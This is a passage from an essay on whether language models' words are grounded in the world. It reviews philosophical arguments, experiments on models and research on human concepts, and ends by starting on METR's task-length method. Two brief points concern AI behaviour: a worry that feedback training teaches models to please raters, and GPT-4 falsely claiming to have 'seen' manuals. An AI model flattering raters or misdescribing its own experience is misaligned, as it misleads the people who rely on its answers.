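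They conclude that reference is the relevant kind of grounding, because the other kinds connect one representation to another without explaining how any of them connects to the world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, accepts this choice, although he thinks the problem remains unsolved for language models. Reference is the right choice for a philosopher asking whether a model's words mean anything, but perception and action matter more for building a machine that can find the lemons in an unfamiliar kitchen.

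### The room and the octopus

John Searle's Chinese room, published in 1980, remains the best-known argument against machine understanding. Searle imagined himself answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book. He could write the replies without understanding them, so he concluded that following rules for handling symbols can't produce understanding.

One objection is that Searle is only part of the system, and the room as a whole might understand Chinese. No single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle denied that the whole room understands, and said that adding cameras and microphones wouldn't change this. Their signals would reach him as more symbols to look up, or "just more Chinese", as *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) puts it. This reply is hard to limit to the room, because a brain also receives only nerve signals.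 Searle believed that brains have causal powers that programs lack. If so, his case depends on those powers, and we can't learn what they are from the story of the room.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller adapted the argument to language models in 2020. In their thought experiment, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never seen a coconut or a tree. Bender and Koller predicted that someone would eventually discover the deception, for example by asking how to build a coconut catapult.

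Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like that, so they retell the story with castaways who never notice the switch. The change weakens the argument, because Bender and Koller predicted a failure that anyone could look for, while the retold version relies on the reader's feeling that the octopus's messages mean nothing. Bender and Koller also define meaning as a relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate. By that definition, a system without intentions can't mean anything, however well it answers.

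A mathematical result supports part of their case. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarises work by Merrill and colleagues on what a learner could extract from assertions alone. If each expression always has the same value, the learner can reproduce the behaviour of someone who knows the meanings. If the value changes with the context, as with "the one on your left", it may be impossible for any program to do so. However, this result concerns the worst case, and ordinary text often describes the context too.

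Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy, who study how people form concepts, begin with how people use words to describe what they see, ask for what they want, follow instructions and change their beliefs. According to Xie and Alanwar, Lake and Murphy found that models trained on patterns in text came close to human judgements of which words are similar, but did not capture the perceptions, goals and beliefs that go with those words. This criticism is easier to test than Searle's because it concerns specific abilities. Parts of it are now out of date, since many current models can describe a photograph and most can follow written instructions. The point about goals is still more accurate than those parts, because a person says "lemon" when she wants one, while a model usually says it in response to a request.

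### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (Floridi, Jia and Tohmé, 2025) argues that models succeed by circumventing the grounding problem. The people who wrote that lemons are sour had tasted one or had learned it from others who had. A model trained on their sentences can repeat and recombine this knowledge without any contact with lemons.

They compare two routes to an answer. A person in a situation h, with certain knowledge and a question, consults reliable texts and arrives at a set of propositions, P_human(h). Alternatively, the person prompts a model and interprets its output as a set of propositions, P_AI(h). The model's answer is sound if

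P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that it contains nothing the reliable texts don't support. Their example is a question about the main inputs to photosynthesis, where the texts give light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that answers "light and carbon dioxide" passes, though its answer is incomplete. One that adds soil fails, and Floridi and colleagues count this as a hallucination.

The formula is a reasonable definition of reliability, but it can't show that models lack grounding, because a gardener who misremembers her biology would fail the test and a machine with no grounding could pass it. The conclusion that models lack grounding comes from another part of their diagram, where an arrow labelled "experience" runs from people to the world and none runs from the model. They defend this difference by saying that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that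 Paris is the capital.

Most people who have never been to Paris also learned about it from other people's words. Floridi and colleagues accept testimony as one way for an author to be connected to the city, so they need to explain why testimony can't also connect a model to it. Their best answer draws on Guy Dove, who argues that people can use language to think about distant and abstract things because they already have a foundation in bodily experience. The dispute is then about whether a system's words can refer through testimony if it learned none of them through direct contact. The dictionary result doesn't settle this. Such a system's words might refer to nothing, or the system might refer to lemons while knowing much less about them than we do.

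Floridi and colleagues also deny that cameras or robot bodies provide grounding, because an image file or a sensor reading is still a representation. But the human brain also receives signals rather than the objects themselves. Signals from the eye reach it along about a million nerve fibres, according to Xie and Alanwar. If working from signals rules out grounding for machines, it also rules it out for people. Floridi and colleagues could answer that people have experiences while machines only process data, but then their argument depends on whether machines can have experiences, which nobody knows how to test. They accept that richer contact with the world might one day provide grounding, and call the question contentious.

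### What relations among words can supply

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that meaning arises from how a system's internal states relate to one another and need not come from contact with objects. On this view, "lemon" means what it does because a thinker can connect it to "fruit", "sour" and "not a lime". Text is full of such relations, so a model trained on it can capture a good part of meaning. The view can also explain why a phrase like "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists.

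Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, goes further and calls the demand for grounded meaning misguided. To use "justice" correctly, he argues, a model need only master its connections to words such as "fairness", "law" and "crime". He adds that nobody refuses to use a calculator because it doesn't know what 1 + 2 truly means. The comparison shows that ungrounded systems can be useful, which few critics deny. Witold Mańczak, the linguist whose theory Borchmann adopts, agreed with Harnad about some words, holding that a language must take their meanings as given or its definitions would go in circles.

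Experiments show that text preserves a surprising amount of the world's structure. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a study by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who showed GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers that computers use to display them. GPT-3 then did well at giving the numbers for other colour names, though tables of colour names and codes are common on the web, so it may have seen many of the answers. In a second, more convincing task, Patel and Pavlick drew small grids out of text characters, told the model which positions counted as "left" or "north" in a few of them, and tested it on new ones. GPT-3 generalised even when they had rotated the directions, so it couldn't simply rely on the usual meaning of "north".

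Another team compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images. They found that a linear formula could translate between the two kinds of vectors, and that the match was closer for larger models. Since neither kind of model had learned from the other's data, the vectors most likely match because the text and images record the same world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière still don't think that matching structure is enough for reference, because such matches are too easy to find. Seven guests around a table could sit in an order that mirrors the colours of the rainbow without any guest representing a colour. Altmeyer and colleagues recovered a rough map from an untrained network, which illustrates the same problem. The structural evidence does show that a text-trained model might need very little outside contact to connect its words to things, much as a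 dictionary reader needs only a small starting vocabulary.

### Reference through other people's use

Long before language models existed, philosophers had explained how people refer to things they know little about. Xie and Alanwar recall two of the main ideas. Saul Kripke argued that someone names a thing and a chain of speakers then passes the name on. Hilary Putnam pointed out that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because experts in her community can tell them apart.

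Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply these ideas to language models. The words in a training set have histories that lead back to the things they name, whereas the octopus story treats text as bare shapes. If such a history lets a person who knows little about elms refer to them, it might let a model do so too. But the history isn't enough by itself, because a parrot that squawks "elm" repeats a word with the same history. Anyone who defends the view that models can refer has to explain how using a word differs from merely reproducing it.

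Coelho Mollo and Millière try to assess grounding using two conditions drawn from philosophical theories of mental representation. The first is that an internal state must carry information about a thing because of a causal link to it, and the system must use that information. Smoke carries information about fire, but it represents fire only for a creature that treats it as a sign of fire. The second is that evolution or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information, so that the state can be wrong. For example, some neurons in the visual system have the function of detecting edges, so when one fires with no edge present, it misrepresents the scene.

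Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the information condition through their training text, because lemons affected people and people wrote about lemons. The function condition is harder to meet, because pretraining gives a model only the function of predicting the next token. If a nonsense poem continues "lemons are" with "blue", then "blue" is the right prediction. Training on human feedback adds a different standard when developers tell the raters to reward truthful answers. A model that then tells a shopper that lemons are blue has failed by that standard, which depends on the actual color of lemons. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this training gives the model's states a function that concerns the world, even if the model has never received an image.

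The argument's weak point is that raters reward what they believe or like, which may not be true. Training might therefore give a model the function of pleasing raters. Coelho Mollo and Millière respond to a related worry by noting that a system can have a function and often fail at it, as prey animals do when they see predators that aren't there. This explains why errors don't rule out reference, but it doesn't show which function a model gets from training. Their case seems stronger for words about software, where automatic tests can set the reward instead of raters' opinions.

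Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that a model's states can be about things, and they leave open whether models understand anything. This is a low standard that even a thermostat meets, because one of its parts has the function of carrying information about temperature, and the thermostat uses that information. So even if they are entirely right, reference of this kind would be little evidence of AGI.

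Reto Gubelmann argues that words get their meaning from shared practices governed by norms, and that human feedback brings models into such practices. Floridi and colleagues reply that adjusting weights after a penalty is different from accepting a reason, and that nobody can hold a model responsible for what it asserts. Both have a point. A chatbot can ask which of two things a user means and keep to the agreed meaning for the rest of the conversation, which is much of what speakers do to stay coordinated. But if it tells a customer something false, the company is responsible.

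### Two experiments

Pavlick, who worked on the colour study, thinks researchers need to characterise the representations inside language models before they can judge whether the models' words are grounded. Two experiments have begun that work.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from OpenAI's GPT models and Google's models. The ratings covered features such as how pleasant a word is, how strongly people experience the thing by smell or touch, and how much they use their hands or feet to interact with it. The models' ratings agreed well with people's on features unrelated to the senses or movement, less well on sensory features, and least well on motor features. Models also trained on images came closer to people on features related to vision. Those models were newer and better in other ways too,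 but the gains appeared in visual features in particular, which is the best sign that the images helped.

The study measures how much a model can report about human experience, which is related to grounding but not the same. A person born without a sense of smell could learn to rate "lemon" as strongly scented, so a perfect match would not have proved that the models were grounded. The poor match on movement suggests that writers leave out much of people's experience of movement.

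In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a mechanism behind grounding. They used transcripts of conversations with young children that include notes on what was happening at the time. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for when it appeared in a note and one for when somebody said it, so nothing in an untrained network linked "book" in a note to "book" in speech. They then trained small networks from scratch to predict the next token.

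In a typical test, a note said that a child had asked for a new book, and the child then said "I love this". The researchers measured how surprising the network found the spoken word "book", using the same logarithmic penalty as in training. They compared this with the surprise when the note named something else, such as a toy. Averaged over 100 nouns with ten contexts each, the gain from having the right object in the scene was

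G = average of [surprise with the wrong object − surprise with the right object]

If G is positive, the network uses the scene to predict the word. G grew steadily during training in transformers, the design behind most language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2. It barely grew in LSTMs, an older design that can't look back at individual earlier words. The researchers checked whether networks had merely learned which notes and spoken words occurred near each other. Those associations explained much of G early in training but less later, while G kept rising.

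They then looked for the parts of the model responsible for this link. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. Late in training, about seven of them mainly carried information from the object in the note to the point just before the spoken word. Switching these off raised the average surprise from 4.77 to 5.62, which roughly halves the probability of the right word. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads left the average at 4.76, so these particular heads help cause the link.

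This part of the study shows less than the word "grounding" in the title suggests. The scene notes are words that a transcriber typed, so the network learned to connect one token with another, which Wu and colleagues acknowledge could be described as "symbol binding". They also ran a version with photographs, processed by a vision network that had never trained on text, and created the mismatched scenes by painting the object out. Switching off about 34 heads raised the surprise from 7.69 to 8.96, compared with 8.11 for random heads. The effect is less clean, but here the network links words to photographs, which real objects helped to produce.

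Floridi and colleagues dismiss even the photographs as another layer of representations, which is consistent with their view that grounding requires experience. If grounding means a link between words and perception, the results with photographs are direct evidence that ordinary next-token training can create one. However, the networks were small. The researchers found similar heads in a full-sized model, LLaVA-1.5, but did not systematically test what happens without them.

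### "Lemon" in three systems

The verdict on a single word changes with both the system and the kind of grounding:

| | Text-only model | Model trained on text and images | Robot with a camera and an arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | Possible, if a chain of writers is enough | Also has a causal link through photographs of lemons | Also has a causal link to the lemon in front of it |
| Perception and action | Has descriptions of lemons but no sensory link | Can link the word to how lemons look, but not to taste or handling | Can link the word to sight and movement, if training made the word matter |
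| Shared use | Can clarify what a user means, but can't answer for its claims | The same, and can discuss a picture | The same, and can settle "that one" by picking it up |

These entries describe what each kind of system could have, but a particular system may fall short. Xie and Alanwar recoloured objects in photographs, such as making a banana purple, and asked six models what colour they saw. The models gave the colour in the picture 64 to 79% of the time. Asking about "the banana" instead of "the object" lowered the probability of that answer by four to nine percentage points, because the word made the models more likely to answer yellow. The models' words were connected to the images, but associations from text competed with what the images showed.

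Models can favor words over sensory evidence by a much larger margin when that evidence is sound. Xie and Alanwar describe a test in which, for instance, a young person's voice says "I am an elderly adult". Twelve audio models chose the answer that matched the voice only 6 to 31% of the time, and the answer that matched the words 64% of the time.

A system may not need a body to connect some of its words with perception and action. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that an agent can get grounded feedback from a digital environment if the environment responds consistently to the agent's actions. A software agent that opens, edits and deletes files gets this kind of feedback about files, but not about physical objects such as lemons. Ma and Narayanan also argue that prediction needs no grounding, and cite models that pass the Turing test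 as proof. Those models are proof only if they are ungrounded, which is the point in dispute.

Having a body doesn't guarantee that a model's words are grounded either. Xie and Alanwar gave simulated robot arms instructions that conflicted with the task they had learned for a scene. In scenes where the robot needed the instruction to know what to do, a control model called OpenVLA-OFT carried out the new instruction 97% of the time. In scenes where the arrangement of objects had always revealed the task during training, it followed the new instruction at most 1% of the time and succeeded at the old task almost as often when the instruction was gibberish. Another control model, π0.5, did the instructed task in 28% of such trials, the old task in 30% and neither in 42%. So a robot that always fetches the lemon from a familiar table may not be using the word "lemon" at all, and a tester would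 have to ask it for something else to find out.

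## Comparing with what is known about human grounding

A person asked to fetch a lemon from an unfamiliar kitchen will usually come back with one. Nobody doubts that her word "lemon" refers to lemons, but cognitive scientists disagree about how her brain makes the connection. Defenders of AGI claims say this disagreement leaves critics without a standard for judging language models. Whether the defenders are right depends on what researchers know about human grounding and what they still can't explain.

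In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) writes that until recently cognitive science had "remarkably little to offer" on the detailed mechanisms of open-ended language, flexible reasoning or creativity. He cites Noam Chomsky, who thought we were no closer than Descartes to understanding how people find new and fitting things to say, and Jerry Fodor, whose "First Law of the Nonexistence of Cognitive Science" holds that the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it. But Chomsky and Fodor were writing about how people choose what to say or believe next. How the word "lemon" connects to the fruit is a narrower problem, and researchers have testable theories about parts of it.

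### Rival theories of concepts

In this research, a person's concept of a lemon is whatever she has stored that lets her recognise lemons, think about them when none are around and understand the word. *The experiential basis of concepts* (2026) recounts that cognitive scientists traditionally treated concepts as symbols in a "language of thought", with no built-in relation to the body. They called these symbols amodal, meaning that their format isn't tied to any one of the senses.

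In 1999, Lawrence Barsalou proposed an alternative he called perceptual symbols. When someone handles a lemon, the brain areas for sight, smell, touch and movement become active, and the brain keeps traces of this activity. When she later thinks about lemons, her brain partly re-runs that activity. Barsalou called these re-runs simulations, and in his theory a concept is the ability to produce them.

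Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza defend an amodal account of concepts. They accept that thinking about a lemon often brings its look and feel to mind. In their view, these sensory details enrich the concept, but someone could lose them and still have the concept.

Karalyn Patterson, Matthew Lambon Ralph and their colleagues combine the two ideas in the hub-and-spoke model. The spokes are brain areas that hold what a person knows through each sense, movement and words. The hub, at the front of the temporal lobes, connects them, so the sight, smell and name of a lemon all lead to the same knowledge.

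Other researchers give language itself a large role. On one such account, people learn sensory facts from which words appear together, such as "yellow" and "ripe" near "banana".

In their simplest versions, the theories make different predictions about what happens when part of the system is missing:

| Theory | If the brain's movement areas are disrupted | If a person has never seen |
|---|---|---|
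| Perceptual symbols | She understands action words less well | Her concepts of things known mainly by sight are different |
| Amodal | She still understands action words | Her concepts are much the same, with less sensory detail |
| Hub-and-spoke | She has some trouble with things people handle | She builds her concepts from the remaining spokes |
| Language-based | She keeps what she learned through words | She knows most about the things people talk about |

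### Does understanding "kick" require the motor system?

In 2004 Olaf Hauk and colleagues asked volunteers in a brain scanner to silently read words such as "lick", "pick" and "kick". As Barsalou's theory predicts, the words activated different parts of the brain's movement areas depending on whether they involved the face, arm or leg, and these parts overlapped with or were close to those active when the volunteers moved their tongue, fingers or feet.

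Mahon and Caramazza predict this finding too. They compare it with Pavlov's dogs, which salivated because they recognised the sound of a bell. Salivating played no part in recognising it. Activity could likewise spread from the concept of kicking to the movements connected with it after the reader has understood the word. They also point to patients with brain damage who can no longer use a hammer properly but can still name one. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* (2025) similarly criticises much of the field for showing mostly correlations between brain states and behaviour.

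The location of the activity is also less informative than it looks. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* (2025) describes studies in which words for large objects activated areas that process visual scenes, even in blind people, who can't have been replaying sights they had never seen. An area labeled "visual" may therefore hold something more abstract, such as layout or shape, that people can also learn through touch or movement.

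Behavioural experiments seemed to offer better evidence. In 2002 Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to judge whether sentences made sense, and to answer by moving a hand towards or away from their body. When a sentence described movement towards the reader, such as "Art handed you the pen", people answered faster if they had to move their hand towards themselves. The difference was 155 milliseconds, or roughly 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds. If simulating the movement is part of understanding the sentence, the simulation should help with a matching movement and interfere with an opposite one.

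This action–sentence compatibility effect became standard evidence for embodied theories of language, until other laboratories had trouble reproducing it. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, tested for it again in 18 laboratories. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part. The team published its analysis plan beforehand, including a rule that an effect under 50 milliseconds would be too small to matter. Participants heard 40 sensible sentences and 40 scrambled ones while holding down a central key. If a sentence made sense, they released the key and pressed another one nearer to or farther from their body, depending on a coloured square.

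After exclusions, the team had data from 1,278 people. No laboratory found a reliable effect. Among the native English speakers, the average time to release the key works out at 1,935 milliseconds whether or not the directions matched.

Some supporters of embodied theories see a pattern behind the null result. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* (2023), a consensus paper, notes that individual results in almost every laboratory formed two clusters. Matching seemed to help people in one cluster and slow down people in the other. The paper suggests that the complicated procedure may have contributed to this. There may be a simpler explanation. Each participant heard different sentences in the matching and mismatching conditions, and the team rotated the sentences between groups of participants. If some sentences take longer to judge, the rotation would make matching look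 helpful in some groups and harmful in others. Whatever the cause, a theory that allows for both results needs to predict which people will show each one.

Even a reliable effect might not have shown that people simulate the whole event. *Sentence-based mental simulations* notes that many of the sentences end in words like "to you", which might by themselves prompt a movement towards the body. Morey and colleagues conclude that their failed replication undermines one family of experiments but has no clear implications for brain-imaging studies or for behavioural tests that work differently. That seems right to me, but the claim that people *need* their motor system to understand language now has much less support than it appeared to have in 2010.

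### Semantic dementia and the case for a hub

The evidence for a hub comes mainly from patients with semantic dementia, who stay fluent while their knowledge of the world fades. The disease gradually destroys the front of the temporal lobes, but early on it largely spares the areas for sight, hearing and movement. Patients lose knowledge of the same things whether a tester uses names, pictures or sounds. If concepts were only traces in those sensory and motor areas, patients should keep most of what they know.

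Patients tend to lose the details that distinguish a thing from similar things before they lose what is typical of the whole group. In a 2003 study, Bozeat and colleagues showed patients pictures of objects and asked them to draw the objects from memory shortly afterwards. One patient drew a duck with four legs, apparently having kept the general idea of an animal but lost what is special about birds.

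Degenerative diseases rarely stay inside one brain region, so researchers have also run experiments on healthy people. Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the front of the temporal lobe. Volunteers became slower at choosing synonyms but not at comparing numbers. In a later experiment, pulses to the same area slowed the naming of every kind of object tested, while pulses to a parietal area involved in handling things slowed only the naming of man-made objects that people handle.

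These experiments are more informative than brain scans because the researchers changed the brain's activity and observed the effect on behaviour. The results fit a hub-and-spoke model better than either extreme. Mahon and Caramazza could still reply that responding more slowly does not mean losing the concept, and the volunteers did still name the objects.

### What people born blind know about animals

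The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could give a blind person an understanding of colour. Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, tested what 20 adults born blind knew about how animals look, and compared them with 20 sighted adults in the laboratory and 35 more online. In the main task, participants sorted 30 cards with animal names, in Braille or print, into piles by shape, then by skin texture and then by colour.

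For every pair of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They measured how closely the two groups' figures agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words. This score is roughly the chance that two random descriptions use the same word.

| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted groups | Ease of description |
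|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind participants knew least about colour, the aspect of appearance that sighted people find easiest to describe. If they had learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey", they should have known most about colour. Sighted participants consistently put pigs and flamingos in a pink pile, and polar bears, sheep and swans in a white one, while the blind group's colour piles showed no such pattern.

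Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. This works well for shape and texture, which tend to follow an animal's ancestry and way of life, but it fails for colour, since being a bird doesn't make a swan white or a crow black. The results support this explanation. When participants sorted animals by colour, the blind group had a slight tendency to put closely related animals together, and the sighted group had none.

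*Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition* (Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis, 2019), a letter to the journal, argues that what sighted people say doesn't help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. This exposes a gap in the argument against learning from descriptions. The experiment measured how easily people can describe colours when asked, but people may seldom mention that a polar bear is white, because everyone they talk to can see it. Blind people might still learn from descriptions when they get them. For example, most know that school buses are yellow, which they could hardly infer from what a bus is for.

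Group averages also hide some of the disagreement between blind and sighted people about other properties. When participants ranked animals by size, the two groups' average rankings were nearly identical, but individual blind participants matched the online group's ranking only 50% of the time on average, compared with 81% for sighted participants. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) reports that both groups knew elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

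Hauptman, Keil and colleagues included a language model in a newer experiment, *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*. They asked 19 adults born blind, 59 sighted adults and a text-only version of GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual. Having many colours helps the fairy-tale book do its job, but not the manual. Both groups and GPT-4 gave more colours to objects like the fairy-tale book. On average, a blind participant's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for a sighted participant's. GPT-4's estimates had a correlation of 0.50 with those of each group.

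Blind participants explained their answers in terms of what the maker would want. One said that storybooks are for children and colours grab a child's attention. GPT-4 justified its answer about manuals with the words "Most I've seen", although it had never seen one.

These studies are evidence against the view that a word means nothing to a person who lacks the relevant sense. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* adds that the brains of people born blind still treat living things as a distinct category, even though their judgements of which birds resemble each other differ from those of sighted people. But the studies don't show that text alone is enough. A blind person can hold a cat, hear a crow and smell a stable, and she learned to talk from people in the same room. Her case shows that a mind can do without one sense, but a text-only model has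 no experience of any. No human case comes close to that, so the human evidence can't settle whether some contact with the world is necessary.

### Why "democracy" is hard for every theory

Theories based on the senses suit concrete concepts such as "lemon" and "duck" better than abstract ones such as "democracy", which has no smell or shape. *The experiential basis of concepts* describes getting from bodily experience to abstract concepts as a well-known challenge for embodied theories.

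On a simulation theory, someone who hears "democracy" might mentally replay seeing ballot boxes, queues and a parliament. But a rigged election has ballot boxes and queues too, and people who understand the word know that it isn't democratic. Supporters of these theories have replied by widening what counts as experience. *Issues in Grounded Cognition* lists emotions, sensations from inside the body, awareness of one's own thinking, and social life. The feeling of having had no say in a decision could well be part of how a person understands democracy. But a citizen can feel that she had a say in a rigged election, so the feeling can't be the whole concept.

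Another proposal is that people understand abstract things through metaphors from bodily experience, as when they talk about the balance of power. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* (2024) treats this and simulation as the two main streams of grounded theory. A metaphor helps only someone who already knows which parts of it apply, for example that power in a democracy can be out of balance but can't be weighed in grams.

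Amodal theories avoid the problem of picturing democracy, since an amodal symbol needn't resemble anything, but they still have to explain what makes a symbol stand for democracy rather than monarchy. This is Harnad's dictionary problem applied to symbols in the head. In the hub-and-spoke model, the hub has little to tie together when a word refers to something with no stable look, sound or movement, so the model has to rely more heavily on what people learn through words.

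Language-based theories do best with abstract ideas like democracy, which people learn about mostly from talk and text. On the "words as social tools" approach, people handle an abstract idea partly through the words themselves and the people who use them. But if "democracy" gets its meaning from its links to "vote", "rights" and "equality", the meanings of those words need explaining too.

Speakers may not even share the concept. Xie and Alanwar describe research that found 5 to 13 measurably different meanings of ordinary nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, each of whom assumed that others meant the same thing. People could settle a disagreement about penguins by looking at one or asking a zoologist, but disagreements about democracy are harder to settle because even experts disagree about which countries qualify.

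### What specialists agree on

*What we mean when we say semantic* (2024), a glossary in which specialists voted on definitions, defines "embodied cognition" in its current sense as the view that concepts consist *exclusively* of sensory and motor features. "Grounded cognition" is the view that concepts contain such features, often alongside more abstract ones that belong to no single sense. These definitions won 93% endorsement, but the experts were voting on what the terms mean, not on which theory is true.

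*Issues in Grounded Cognition* reports that the most widely accepted view is a hybrid, in which people have both kinds of representation and use whichever suits the task. This view fits the evidence from dementia and blindness. It is also rather easy to accept, because it can accommodate almost any result until someone specifies which tasks need which kind.

The theories also leave out reference, meaning what a thought is about, which matters a great deal for the dispute about models. They mostly concern the form in which a brain stores knowledge. Even if Barsalou were entirely right and a person's concept of a lemon were a re-run of sensing yellow, sour and waxy, the same re-run would fit a convincing fake. It therefore can't by itself explain why her word "lemon" refers only to the fruit. A brain-imaging study can't settle that either. Defenders who say that nobody has explained human grounding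 are right about reference but only partly right about the connection between words and the senses.

### What follows from not knowing

Critics who judge language models by a theory of human understanding can't be more certain of that standard than researchers are of the theory. In 2010 a critic could reasonably have cited the compatibility effect to argue that people understand "hand me the pen" by simulating the movement, and that language models can't understand it because they have no motor system to simulate it with. Doubts about the effect have since seriously weakened that argument, although nobody has learned anything new about models. A critic who points to something that people can do and a model can't avoids this risk, because the comparison doesn't depend on a theory of how people do it.

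The same ignorance counts against claims that models work as people do, because establishing that two mechanisms match requires knowing both. Sripada, for example, thinks language models and humans have probably converged on some of the same principles. He points out that researchers can inspect, damage and retrain a working model, which gives them a way to start explaining creative language that they never had with people. I think he is right about that, and he adds that explaining the model wouldn't by itself explain the person.

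Hauptman and colleagues found that GPT-4's estimates agreed equally well overall with those of blind and sighted people. But when they looked only at the difference in colours within each pair of objects, GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.60 with blind people's and 0.23 with sighted people's, and the second figure was too low to distinguish from chance. With just 30 pairs, some of the gap between the two correlations may be luck, but it is still a reason not to infer a shared mechanism from similar scores. This objection applies less to Chen and colleagues than to Sripada, because Chen and colleagues claim that models have general intelligence, not that they get it the way humans do.

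Some defenders go further and suggest that if we can't explain how people's words refer to things, we have no grounds to deny that a model's words do. This confuses lacking an explanation with lacking evidence. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for some 70 years before John Vane worked out how in 1971. Until then, the missing explanation was no reason to doubt that aspirin worked or to assume that other pills did.

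Our evidence that people refer to lemons is that they bring back the right fruit from unfamiliar kitchens, notice when someone has handed them a lime, and correct each other when they get it wrong. Knowing that a speaker is human is further evidence, as Maudlin argued, and we got the concept of intelligence from people, as Vannacci says. None of this carries over to a model, but a model's own successes could provide the same kind of evidence if testers rule out shortcuts like those of the robots that ignored their instructions.

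Findings about people can also suggest better tests of models. People with semantic dementia tend to lose knowledge of a thing's name and knowledge of its picture together, which is good evidence that the two depend on something shared. Researchers could disable parts of a model trained on text and images and see whether its knowledge of the word "duck" and its ability to recognise a duck also fail together. If they failed separately, the model would be connecting words and pictures differently from a human hub, though it might still connect them well enough to be useful.

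### The social and embodied view

In *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (2026), linguist Celeste Rodriguez Louro and biologist Jennifer Rodger argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. Infants begin to learn through touch, movement, imitation and shared attention, and these experiences ground the abstract reasoning that comes later. Scientists depend on methods and institutions that no individual invented. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger therefore consider it a category error to compare a model with one person sitting an exam.

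The origin of Nicaraguan Sign Language supports the claim that a community is important. Xie and Alanwar recount how deaf children at a newly expanded school turned home-made signing systems into a structured language within two cohorts. The innovations came from children who had joined the community before about age ten, none of whom had brought a structured language from home.

Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) hypothesise in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers, that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence. One of their reasons is that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies. This is a weak reason, since those agents are also all made of living cells and need oxygen. Their better reason is that an agent that acts on its surroundings learns what its actions do and can adapt when things change. That is a reason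 to expect a body to help, but it doesn't show that a body is necessary.

The usual reply to both arguments is that having an ability doesn't depend on how it was acquired. Most pianists learned to read music at a keyboard, but a pianist who loses the use of her hands can still read a score. Likewise, a system might learn in another way what children learn through touch and imitation. This reply supports the possibility but doesn't show that any existing model has done it.

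The reply is also less effective against the social half of the argument, because much of what Rodriguez Louro and Rodger describe is ongoing. People keep negotiating what words mean, forming commitments and answering for what they say. A system that did none of this would lack a current ability, whatever its history. But the claim that AI systems take no part in the cultural processes behind human intelligence is too sweeping. According to Xie and Alanwar, words that ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in spontaneous human speech within two years of its release. AI systems therefore already help shape the language people share, although this is much less than being answerable to those people.

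Treating intelligence as collective also changes the standard to what humanity has achieved together, which no single person meets. Chen and colleagues claim only that models match individuals. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger have a good answer to people who say that AI is about to surpass human intelligence as a whole. To answer Chen and colleagues, they would have to show which of an individual's abilities the models lack.

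## Judging a claim that AGI is near

Whatever today's models lack, a company might build one that has it within a few years. Nobody can test a machine that doesn't exist yet, so anyone judging an imminence claim has to examine the argument for the date. A typical argument runs: "Models can do programming tasks that take a skilled person two days, and that length keeps doubling every few months, so we'll have AGI by 2028." It combines four things:

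- a definition of AGI, which the speaker hasn't given
- a trend, in this case the growing length of tasks
- an assumption that the trend will continue until 2028
- an assumption that the trend measures what AGI needs

### How METR measures the length of tasks

The trend that people cite most comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its staff introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They pay skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and record how long each one takes. They then give the same tasks to a model and fit a curve that predicts its chance of success from the human time. The curve has this form:

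p(t) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^k]

Here t is the time a task takes a person, and k sets how quickly the model's chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, p is 0.5, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which p is 0.8.

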